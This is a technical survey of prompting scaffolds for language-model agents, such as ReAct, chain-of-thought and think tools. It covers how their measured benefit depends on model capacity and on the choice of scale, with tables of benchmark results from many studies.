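# Prompting scaffolds for language-model agents, and how their benefit depends on model capacity

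## What prompting scaffolds are and how their benefit is measured

A prompting scaffold is a fixed structure that developers put around a language model to make it a better agent. An agent here is a language model that acts over many steps in an environment such as a website, a code repository or a simulated house. At each step, it picks an action and reads the result. Some scaffolds are a single line of instruction, such as telling the model to reason in writing before each action. Others add solved examples to the prompt, have the model criticise its own draft, or split the work between a planner and a worker. Scaffolds do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, so they are easy to try.

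Prompting scaffolds help some models more than others. A common view is that weak models need them, while strong models don't and may even do worse with them. The literature uses "scaffold", "capacity" and "gain" in several ways, and the definitions chosen can change whether a test supports this view.

### The agent loop and what each scaffold adds

A language model on its own only generates text from text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the minimum needed to make it an agent: a loop in which software sends the prompt to the model, carries out the action in the model's output, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is roughly 100 lines of Python, consisting of a while loop,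 one prompt template, one command-line tool, a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a notation for the agent loop. At step *t* the agent has a context *c*ₜ, which holds every observation and action so far, and it chooses its next action *a*ₜ with probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). The model's weights fix π, so a scaffold can change only the contents of the context, or how often and in what order the software calls the model.

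Suppose the task, in a text game that simulates a house, is to put a clean mug on the coffee table. In the bare loop, the model receives the task and a description of the room. It outputs "go to countertop 1", the game responds that a mug and a plate are there, and the model outputs "take mug 1". It then washes the mug at the sink and puts it on the coffee table. Agents that only act tend to skip subgoals, such as washing the mug, or lose track of where things are. One agent in the ReAct experiments kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one.

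The smallest addition is a written thought. Before its first move, the model writes that it must find a mug, wash it and carry it to the table, and that mugs are usually on counters or in cabinets. Yao and colleagues treat a thought as an extra kind of action by enlarging the set of actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought changes nothing in the house and returns no observation, but it joins the context that every later action depends on. In ReAct, the prompt format built on this idea, the model repeatedly writes a thought, writes an action and reads an observation.

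A demonstration is a solved example in the prompt. The ReAct prompts for household tasks contain two demonstrations, each a complete transcript of another household game with thoughts that a person wrote. ReAct as published therefore combines two scaffolds, demonstrations and thoughts. To measure what the thoughts contribute, Yao and colleagues compared these prompts with a control that used the same transcripts without the thoughts. The prompts with thoughts did better.

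In a planning scaffold, the model lists all the steps before it acts. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a version in which the model writes its plan without access to tools, and a fresh prompt then passes the plan on for execution. In the mug task, the model would write this plan before looking on any counter, so the plan could fail if a counter turned out to be empty. Starace also tested a scaffold with separate roles, in which a planner breaks up the task, an actor carries out the pieces with tools, and a rater reviews progress and either signals completion or calls for revision. A rater might notice that the mug hadn't been washed. Each role has its own prompt, and one model can fill all of them.

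In both self-critique and reflection, the model reviews its own work, but only reflection uses new information from the environment. In self-critique, the model drafts "put mug 1 on coffeetable 1", and a second prompt has it compare the draft with the task. It may notice that the mug is still dirty, but it has learned nothing new from the house, so the review can be no better than its own judgement. In reflection, the model writes down a lesson after the game ends in failure, such as "wash the mug before going to the table", and the software places that lesson in the context of the next attempt.

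### Scaffold and harness

Many papers use "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably. Barbaste and colleagues call them near-synonyms, but when they need a distinction, they use "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product around it. Gertler and colleagues report a different distinction, between what developers assemble before the model runs and the software that then executes it. They drop this distinction because agents keep reassembling their own prompts as they run.

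For questions about prompting, the useful distinction is between part and whole. The harness is all the software around the model. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four things of it: a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control that does not rely on the model's obedience. Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, shorten this to "Agent = Model + Harness" and count prompts and worked examples among the harness's parts. The scaffold is the part made of prompt structure and control loop. (An evaluation harness is something else again: software that runs a finished agent on test tasks and scores it.)

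The distinction matters because changing the harness changes many things at once. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 50 mobile-programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved one task (2%) in the harness OpenCode and six (12%) in Cursor. The difference is only five tasks, and the tools, context handling and prompts all differed, so it doesn't measure the effect of any one prompt.

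### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of test sets, scored by the share of tasks that the agent completes or answers correctly.

- ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with six types of task like the one with the mug.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy one that fits a written request.
- HotpotQA consists of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages.
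- GAIA has 466 general-assistant tasks in three levels of difficulty, which call for web browsing, file reading and reasoning over several steps.
- SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked selection of real GitHub issues, which the agent must resolve by editing the code.
- Terminal-Bench sets command-line jobs such as compiling code or configuring a system; version 2.0 has 89 of them, each with automatic tests, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

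### Three meanings of capacity

Model capacity is how capable a model is without the scaffold. Researchers measure it by parameter count, product tier or unscaffolded score, and these measures can rank models differently.

Parameter count is the number of weights in a model. Yao and colleagues compared versions of Google's PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Developers of closed models rarely publish the count, and some open models have two counts because they use only some of their parameters at a time. One Qwen3.5 model tested in *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) has 122 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion at a time. Models with similar counts can also perform very differently. Cho ran two models of about 2 billion parameters on 24 small file-editing and reporting tasks with a minimal prompt. Qwen3.5:2B solved none, while Gemma4:e2B solved 22, one fewer than a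 model with 120 billion parameters. Cho ran each task only once, but the difference between the two small models is too large to be due to chance.

Product tier is the developer's own ranking of its models, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It orders the models but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Models in different tiers can also differ in age as well as size, as they do in Starace's set of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

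The most direct measure of a model's capacity is its score without the scaffold. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, define a model's base capability as its score under the starting harness, before any improvements. Models can rank differently by this measure depending on the benchmark. In their data, GPT-OSS-120B scores higher than Qwen3-235B on SWE-bench Verified (26.2% vs. 20.7%) but lower on SkillsBench, a test of following written procedures (0.0% vs. 4.7%). The gain from a scaffold is calculated by subtracting this same baseline score, so an unlucky baseline run makes a model look both weaker and more responsive to the scaffold than it is.

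Comparing models from different developers also makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Two models of equal size may differ in training data, in the output formats they have practised and in how well they follow instructions, and any of these could change how they respond to a prompt. Only models from one family, which share architecture and training methods, allow a clean comparison by size, and few studies include one. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, chose five Qwen and five DeepSeek models for this reason, but each series consists of successive releases (Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.7-Max) rather than different sizes. They also acknowledge that models may have been trained specifically on tasks like those in SWE-bench. The PaLM comparison is old, but it does vary size within one family.

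### The scaffold effect and the interaction

The scaffold effect is *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is a model's success rate with the scaffold and *p*₀ is its success rate on the same tasks without it. The effect can be negative. Headroom is 1 − *p*₀, the share of tasks the model fails without the scaffold, and is the most that a scaffold could add. An interaction is a difference in the scaffold effect between models. The claim that scaffolds help weak models most is about an interaction, so testing it requires more than one model.

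Studies differ in what they mean by "without the scaffold", so the baseline needs checking in each one. Yao and colleagues compare ReAct with a prompt that has demonstrations but no thoughts, whereas Starace uses ReAct as the baseline. Starace's ReAct agent also had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so any difference between ReAct and the others may reflect the tools as well as the loop. Starace's main statistic is the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold. Because this gap can never be negative, it shows how sensitive a model is to the choice of scaffold but not whether structure helps.

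Even with a clean baseline, which model appears to benefit more can depend on the scale used to measure the gain. If a scaffold raises a weak model's success rate from 20% to 30% and a strong model's from 80% to 88%, the weak model gains more in percentage points (10 versus 8). Statisticians often prefer to compare rates by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because the same effect produces a smaller percentage-point change near 0 and 100. The weak model's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.43, an increase of 0.54 in log-odds. The strong model's odds rise from 4 to 7.33, an increase of 0.61, so the strong model gains more on this scale.

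| Measure of the gain | Weak model, 20% to 30% | Strong model, 80% to 88% | Larger gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | 10 | 8 | weak |
| Log-odds | 0.54 | 0.61 | strong |
| Relative rise in successes | 50% | 10% | weak |
| Share of failures removed | 12.5% | 40% | strong |

None of these measures is right for every purpose. Percentage points show how many more tasks will get done. Log-odds suit comparisons between models with very different baselines, and Starace's regression, that study's formal test for an interaction, uses them. Log-odds are undefined when the baseline is exactly zero.

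The choice of scale can also make a scaffold's benefit appear to depend on capacity. A scaffold that adds 0.54 to every model's log-odds of success adds about 3 percentage points to a model that starts at 5%, 10 at 20%, 13 at 50%, 7 at 80% and 2 at 95%. In percentage points, the benefit appears to rise with capacity and then fall, although there is no interaction between scaffold and capacity on the log-odds scale.

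This bears on real results. Lin and colleagues gave models written procedures distilled from earlier attempts and recorded each model's best gain over three versions. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B went up 4.4 points from a base of 3.6%, Qwen3-235B went up 19.3 from 20.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 went up 2.6 from 74.2%. They describe this as a benefit that peaks in the middle. In log-odds the three gains come to about 0.85, 0.94 and 0.14. The drop at the strong end survives the change of scale, while most of the rise at the weak end disappears. (Lin and colleagues do have separate evidence that weak models often failed to load or follow the procedures.)

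### Three hypotheses

The common view is that scaffolds help less as model capacity grows. Cho calls a version of this view a prevalent assumption, and Starace registered it as a prediction before collecting data. The usual explanation is that stronger models have less room to improve. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that scaffolding helps most where a model leaves correctable errors, and that it can disturb already correct answers on stronger models. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites a case on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which an optimised harness improved Claude Haiku 4.5 more than Claude Opus 4.6.

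The opposite hypothesis is that the benefit grows with capacity, because a model must be capable enough to use the structure. Contrary to Starace's prediction, Opus, Anthropic's top tier, gained most on the harder GAIA tasks. A third possibility is that the benefit rises with capacity as models become able to use the scaffold, then falls once they no longer need it.

A scaffold's benefit may also depend on something about the model other than its capacity. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three coding harnesses across seven models and found that which harness did better depended on the model. This is an interaction between harness and model, but it need not follow any ranking of the models by strength.

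Hu and colleagues found all three patterns by comparing two harnesses, the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the fuller OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points to 2.67 as the Qwen models improved. With DeepSeek models on the same tasks, the lead started small, grew, and then nearly disappeared with the strongest model (34.3% against 33.7%). On ProgramBench, where the agent must write a program from scratch, only the newest models in each family consistently did better with OpenCode.

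## Prompts that make the model reason before each action

ReAct is one of the most widely used agent scaffolds. Its effect is easy to isolate by comparing it with an action-only prompt, a control that leaves out the thoughts.

### How ReAct works

On a HotpotQA question, Yao and colleagues run the loop as follows.

1. The prompt opens with six demonstrations, each a question that a person solved using Wikipedia, with that person's thoughts written in. The new question comes last.
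2. The model writes a thought. The software adds it to the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), and nothing else happens.
3. The model writes an action. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, "lookup" returns the next sentence on that page with a given phrase in it, and "finish" submits an answer.
4. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the context.
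5. The model returns to step 2, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit of seven rounds.

One of the demonstrations uses a question about the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building. Answering it requires finding the elevation of the region that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into.

| Thought | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the orogeny, then the region, then the region's elevation | search: Colorado orogeny | An episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
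| Nothing here on the eastern sector, so look it up | lookup: eastern sector | It extends into the High Plains |
| Now find the elevation of the High Plains | search: High Plains | The name refers to two different regions |
| Try the American one | search: High Plains (United States) | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| That answers the question | finish: 1,800 to 7,000 ft | |

Deleting the first column turns this into the action-only demonstration. The five actions stay the same, but the model now has to infer why a search about mountains leads to a search about plains.

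A household game in ALFWorld can take more than 50 steps, most of which don't need a written thought. For these games and for WebShop, Yao and colleagues wrote thoughts only where they were useful, such as when the agent finishes a subgoal or has to guess where an object might be. They let the model choose when to write its own. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) trains the model to make that choice. At each turn, the model either writes reasoning *r*ₜ and then draws an action from π(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ, *r*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the context so far, or draws an action directly from π(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ). The aim is to skip unnecessary reasoning without lowering the success rate.

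### The original results

Yao and colleagues ran their main ReAct tests on PaLM 540B, which Google has since retired, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. Adding thoughts helped most in ALFWorld. With the best of six ReAct prompts, the model solved 71% of 134 games, against 45% with the best action-only prompt. Even with the worst ReAct prompt, it solved 48%. On WebShop, adding thoughts raised success from 30.1% to 40.0% of 500 requests.

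On HotpotQA, adding thoughts raised the score only from 25.7% to 27.4%. The model did slightly better without a search tool, scoring 28.7% when it answered directly and 29.4% when it reasoned in writing first. Yao and colleagues read 200 runs by hand to find out why. When the model reasoned without searching, 56% of its failures came from made-up facts, a problem they did not find in the failed ReAct runs. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% without search, and in another 23% the search had returned nothing useful. A frequent reasoning error was repeating the same thought and action in a loop. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), ReAct agents also repeated steps or ran out of their ten turns on two of three datasets.

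The content of the thoughts seems to have mattered for PaLM. In another control, Yao and colleagues rewrote the ALFWorld demonstrations so that each thought only restated the goal and the current subgoal, leaving out where objects were likely to be and when a subgoal was complete. With the best prompt of this kind, PaLM solved 53% of the games, 18 points below full ReAct.

### Smaller models and the limits of a prompt

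Yao and colleagues also compared four prompts (direct answers, reasoning without search, action-only and ReAct) on HotpotQA with three sizes of PaLM. ReAct, which adds thoughts to the action-only prompt, scored lowest of the four at 8 and 62 billion parameters. With the strongest model, it scored slightly higher than the action-only prompt. This is the opposite of the common view that scaffolds help weak models most.

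They then fine-tuned (trained further) the two smaller models on 3,000 ReAct runs that ended in correct answers, and did the same for each of the other three methods. Fine-tuning moved ReAct from the worst of the four methods to the best. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ReAct runs beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model likewise beat the prompted 540-billion-parameter model.

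So the small models could alternate between reasoning and acting, but they couldn't learn to do both from six examples in a prompt. Some of the rise in scores must come from practice at the task, but this doesn't explain the change in ranking, since the other methods had 3,000 examples of their own. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from a single benchmark, on which the thoughts made little difference even for the largest model.

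A similar pattern had already appeared in work without agents. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added worked reasoning to the demonstrations for single questions in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, so that the model would write out its steps before answering. The three PaLM models scored as follows on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

| PaLM model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
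| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 | −0.19 |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 | +1.39 |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 | +1.80 |

The benefit grows with size on both scales. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, though in their data it seems to depend on the model family. LaMDA, an older Google model, gained only 2.5 points at 68 billion parameters. The smaller models tended to write fluent but illogical steps, and often repeated themselves without reaching an answer the software could read.

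The benefit also depended on how much room the model had to improve. The largest GPT-3 model already solved 90.9% of one-step arithmetic problems, and writing out the steps lowered its score to 88.8%. The same scaffold can therefore fail on a weak model because the model can't use it, and on a strong model because there are few errors left to fix.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra text helped only by giving the model more computation. They had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and in another test they had it write the reasoning after the answer. Neither method worked noticeably better than having the model answer directly.

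Newer small models still have trouble with ReAct's format. In *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B often broke the required output format, so the software could not connect one step to the next and the run ended with a default label. Parameter count doesn't settle the matter, however. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) ran ReAct on ALFWorld with a range of small open models and got the best results from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, which beat the base version of the same size. (There was no action-only control, so the test can't show whether the thoughts helped.)

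Fine-tuning does not always make the thoughts useful, either. It did in *Pre-Act* (2025), which extends ReAct with a multi-step plan. A smaller model trained on such traces completed 82% of goals in simulated conversations, while a larger GPT model completed 64% when prompted in the same style and 32% with ReAct. But *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) trained a web agent with 4 billion parameters to write a short thought before each action, and it scored 4.0 points lower and was seven times slower than the same agent trained without thoughts. The lower score may be partly due to the quality of the training thoughts. An untuned model with 8 billion parameters wrote them, and for 43% of the steps it was given the correct action beforehand, so those thoughts were explanations after the fact.

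### Do the thoughts cause the gain?

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, by Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), is the most detailed challenge to ReAct. They kept ReAct's tasks and demonstrations and changed one feature of the prompt at a time. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 8B, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

To test the place of the thoughts, they gathered all the thoughts in each demonstration into a single one at the start. A second version also replaced the names of objects and locations with phrases such as "the object". Four more versions changed the content:

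- a placebo, in which the thoughts were general encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step
- the same thoughts with their sentences in reverse order
- demonstrations with failed actions added
- failed actions followed by an explanation of the failure

The last group of changes made the demonstrations less like the task. Bhambri and colleagues replaced 36 names with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet". They changed the goal location and added pointless repeated actions, or cut the example to the shortest possible solution. They also replaced one or both demonstrations with examples of a different household task, such as heating an object when the agent had to clean one. Most of the actions in these examples were still relevant, because the household tasks share up to 80% of their actions.

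The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, in percent. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games and the others 60.

| Model | Action-only | ReAct | Thoughts at start | Placebo thoughts | Synonyms | Both examples from another task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 13.3 | 0 |
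| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 6.6 |

The similarity of the examples to the task had by far the largest effect. When both examples came from another task, every model's success rate fell below 7%. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate dropped from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct succeeds because the models largely copy a closely matching example from the prompt, rather than because of the thoughts.

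The evidence against the thoughts themselves is weaker. Moving them to the start of the example helped all four OpenAI models, so alternating between thought and action doesn't seem to be essential. But the prompt with thoughts at the start still has the model reason before it acts, and it beat the action-only prompt for three of the four models tested with both. The exception is the June 2023 GPT-4, which solved 42 of 60 games without thoughts and 16 with ReAct.

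Placebo thoughts did about as well as real ones for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and better for both versions of GPT-4. For Claude 3 Opus, they cut the number of solved games from 34 to 18, which is evidence against the claim that the content of the thoughts is irrelevant. Smaller differences in the table may be noise. The published margins of error are about ten points either way for all models, which fits a sample of 100 games, but with 60 games the margin is closer to 13 points for a success rate near 50%.

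Bhambri and colleagues found that the models often failed to act on their thoughts. The action following a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B are missing from the table because they solved no games with any prompt. Llama repeated incorrect actions until it ran out of steps. GPT-4o put explanations before its commands, and the software accepted only bare commands. GPT-4o failed more because of its output format than a lack of ability. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o with ReAct scored 89% on 55 ALFWorld tasks.

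The WebShop results add little because no model scored above 9% with any prompt, which left hardly any room for a difference to show. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that scores were low because their randomly chosen shopping requests no longer resembled the demonstrations. But GPT-4o with ReAct scored about 2% in their test and 82% in Zhou and colleagues' test, so other differences in the set-up probably contributed to such a large gap.

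Both environments are text-based, have a small set of allowed actions and come with demonstrations. The results do not show whether thoughts help in open-ended work, such as research on the live web or repairs to a large codebase, or when the prompt has an instruction to reason but no examples. Bhambri and colleagues' tests show that ReAct needs well-matched demonstrations. However, they do not report an action-only prompt with mismatched examples, so it is unclear whether thoughts would reduce the loss in performance when the match is poor.

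ReAct's benefit shows no clear trend with model capacity. Compared with the action-only prompt, ReAct scores 6.7 points lower with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 6.7 higher with GPT-3.5 Instruct, 43.3 lower with the June 2023 GPT-4 and 13.3 higher with Claude 3 Opus. The two largest models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, show the largest loss and the largest gain.

### Later comparisons with action-only prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested four stronger models with and without ReAct's written thoughts, on 55 tasks per benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models here, so they could produce a chain of thought even without the scaffold. Each cell gives the success rate without written thoughts, then with them.

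| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.4 → 83.6 | 78.2 → 70.9 | 30.9 → 27.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.6 → 94.5 | 87.3 → 70.9 | 32.7 → 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 → 83.6 | 70.9 → 78.2 | 40.0 → 43.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.5 → 89.1 | 89.1 → 76.4 | 43.6 → 30.9 |

Thoughts helped three of the four models in the household games and hurt three of the four on WebShop. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the games require the agent to plan and keep track of subgoals, while shopping mostly involves carrying out simple steps. The evidence for this is weak, because one task changes a score by 1.8 points. The largest difference was on WebShop, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed nine fewer tasks with thoughts. Only that difference would be hard to attribute to chance if it were the only comparison, but it is one of twelve.

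*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a similar split by task for agents that act on images of their surroundings. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 had to think before choosing each action, they did better at perception and planning but worse at tasks that require precise movement, such as alignment and navigation.

Thoughts can also help a larger scaffold without being its main source of benefit. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system that solves grid puzzles and includes a "think" tool, which lets the model write private notes. Without the tool, the system scored lower but still solved 51.75% of the puzzles, compared with 30.00% for a single chain-of-thought prompt and 15.50% for the bare model. The test does not separate the effect of the notes from the effect of generating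 more text.

### ReAct and native function calling

Most current agents can call tools without a ReAct prompt, through native function calling. The model's developer trains it to output tool calls in a fixed structure, and the software sends it descriptions of the tools through a dedicated channel. The model does not need to write a thought before the call. Under ReAct, the thought and the action are both ordinary text, and the software has to extract the action. Switching between the two methods therefore changes both the output format and where the reasoning appears.

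*MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 600 requests involving 188 tools. A language model judged the answers, and on a sample of 60 it agreed with the majority of three human experts 92% of the time.

| Model | ReAct | Native calling | ReAct minus native |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 30.7 | −2.9 |
| o3-mini | 51.2 | 50.0 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.7 | 53.0 | −4.3 |
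| Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.2 | 58.0 | −8.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.3 | 42.0 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.7 | 40.2 | +24.5 |

With 600 requests, differences of less than about six points could be due to chance. Setting those aside, one model did better with native calling and two did better with ReAct. The pattern doesn't follow capacity, since Qwen3-235B had the highest ReAct score and also lost the most without ReAct. The test didn't include several sizes of any one model family, so it can't show whether the PaLM result holds for newer models.

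Most of Qwen's drop with native calling came from requests that required tools from more than one server, where the model had to choose from up to about 128 tools. It averaged 57% with ReAct and 17% with native calling on these requests, compared with 72% and 63% on single-server requests. Guo and colleagues found that with native calling the model often failed to make a necessary call and ended the run early with a wrong answer. Claude's thinking mode was on under both methods, so its better score with native calling probably reflects the format more than any lack of reasoning.

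*MCPVerse* (2025) moved the tool descriptions into the prompt without adding ReAct's thoughts, which helps separate the effect of the format from that of the thoughts. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 15.1% with this prompt, against 62.4% with native calling, and often made up the tools' responses instead of waiting for them. *MCPVerse* attributes this to a mismatch between the prompt's format and the format the model learned in training. Qwen3-235B also did worse with the text prompt (38.0% against 53.2%), whereas it did better with ReAct in Guo and colleagues' test. That test used a version of Qwen3 trained to reason, as well as a different prompt and different tools, so ReAct's advantage there may not extend to the rest of the Qwen family.

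## Models already trained to reason

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, even without being told to. Developers usually train these reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more likely. Telling these models to think first may therefore be redundant.

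### Built-in reasoning in the agent loop

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which describes a family of models built for agent work, writes out an agent's run as

(*r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, *r*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *r*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *o*ₙ)

where *r* is reasoning, *a* is an action and *o* is the result. The order is the same as in ReAct, but the model learned it in training instead of from examples in the prompt. This is called interleaved thinking.

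A ReAct thought stays in the context, whereas built-in reasoning sits in a separate block, which some harnesses delete before the next call. The official code for τ²-bench, a test with simulated customer-service conversations, deletes all of this reasoning. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that this lowered scores by 3–5 points compared with keeping the reasoning since the user's latest message. Keeping earlier reasoning also helped the MiniMax models, most of all in long searches and software engineering, and it improved results on all seven benchmarks in *DeepTool* (2026).

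But keeping more reasoning does not always help. In *SWE-AGILE* (2026), an agent solved 12.42% of SWE-bench Verified when it kept its whole reasoning history and 15.83% when it kept only the current step's reasoning. If a harness deletes the model's built-in reasoning, however, a prompted thought may not be redundant, since it could be the only record of why the agent acted as it did. None of these four studies tested that.

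### Step-by-step instructions on single questions

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, tested the effect of asking models to think step by step about single questions. Reasoning models gained little or no accuracy from the instruction, and their responses took noticeably longer. Models without built-in reasoning generally improved a little on average, but their answers became more variable, and they sometimes missed questions they would otherwise have got right.

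Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three prompts on the GSM8K word problems. One contained only the problem, and another added "Let's think step-by-step". The third also told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

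| Model | Problems | No instruction | Step by step | Step by step with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion" because the rules did better than the plain step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o but worse on GPT-5. The lead on GPT-4o is only four problems and could be due to chance. The evidence for the loss on GPT-5 is stronger, with 79 errors under the rules and 48 under the step-by-step prompt on the full set. The rules cancelled GPT-5's gain from the step-by-step prompt but did not push its score below what it got with no instruction.

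Khan's explanation is that a strong model takes the rules too literally. One problem takes 25% off a $40 shirt and then another 10% off the sale price. With the rules, GPT-5 stopped at $30, on the grounds that the problem gave no dollar figure for the sale price. This explanation rests on very few cases, since Khan classified only three GPT-5 errors under the rules. One GPT-4o response classified as a mistake under the plain prompt also reaches the right answer.

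The plain instruction still seems useful in these results. It added 5 points for GPT-4o and 2.4 for GPT-5, which are nearly equal gains in log-odds (0.59 and 0.52). Some of the gain may come from the format. The step-by-step prompt asked for the answer after the reasoning, and when the scoring software found no marked answer, it took the last number in the reply.

An instruction to think can also change which model handles the prompt. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a deeper reasoning model and a router that picks between them. The router's choice depends partly on phrases in the prompt such as "think hard about this".

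### A place to think between tool calls

Agents keep receiving information after they start work, so reasoning at the outset may not be enough. In March 2025, Anthropic described a "think" tool for Claude. According to the definition reproduced in *The "think" tool* (Willison, 2025), the tool adds a piece of text to the log without fetching information or changing anything else. A call to it is much like a ReAct thought, and the model can make one at any point.

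Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, following a written policy and editing a database. On the airline tasks, success rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when Claude had the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Without those examples, the tool helped less, about as much as extended thinking, Claude's built-in reasoning. On the retail tasks, which have a simpler policy, the tool alone raised success from 78.3% to 81.2%.

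Much of the airline gain therefore came from the examples. Anthropic did not test the examples without the tool, or the tool together with extended thinking, so the results can't show whether the tool helps a model that is already reasoning.

Anthropic attributes the benefit to timing. Extended thinking took place before Claude began its response, while the tool let Claude stop and think after receiving a tool result. Anthropic recommended the tool for long chains of calls, detailed policies and decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. It found no benefit when the task needed a single call, several calls at once or only simple instruction-following. In those cases, little new information arrives between the first round of reasoning and the action. Anthropic has since added a note to the page recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases, because extended thinking has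 improved. One would expect this if built-in reasoning now also runs between tool calls.

The puzzle-solving system in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* also scored 5.75 points higher with its think tool than without it, though removing the tool lowered the cost by 32%.

In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) required agents to use the tool before every step. They tested this on τ-bench and a set of phone tasks, running each task three times. The table shows success rates in percent, first without the tool and then with it.

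| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.1 → 59.7 | 43.3 → 35.3 | 39.3 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 → 65.5 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 46.7 → 45.2 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 → 69.6 | 50.7 → 42.0 | 24.9 → 28.7 |
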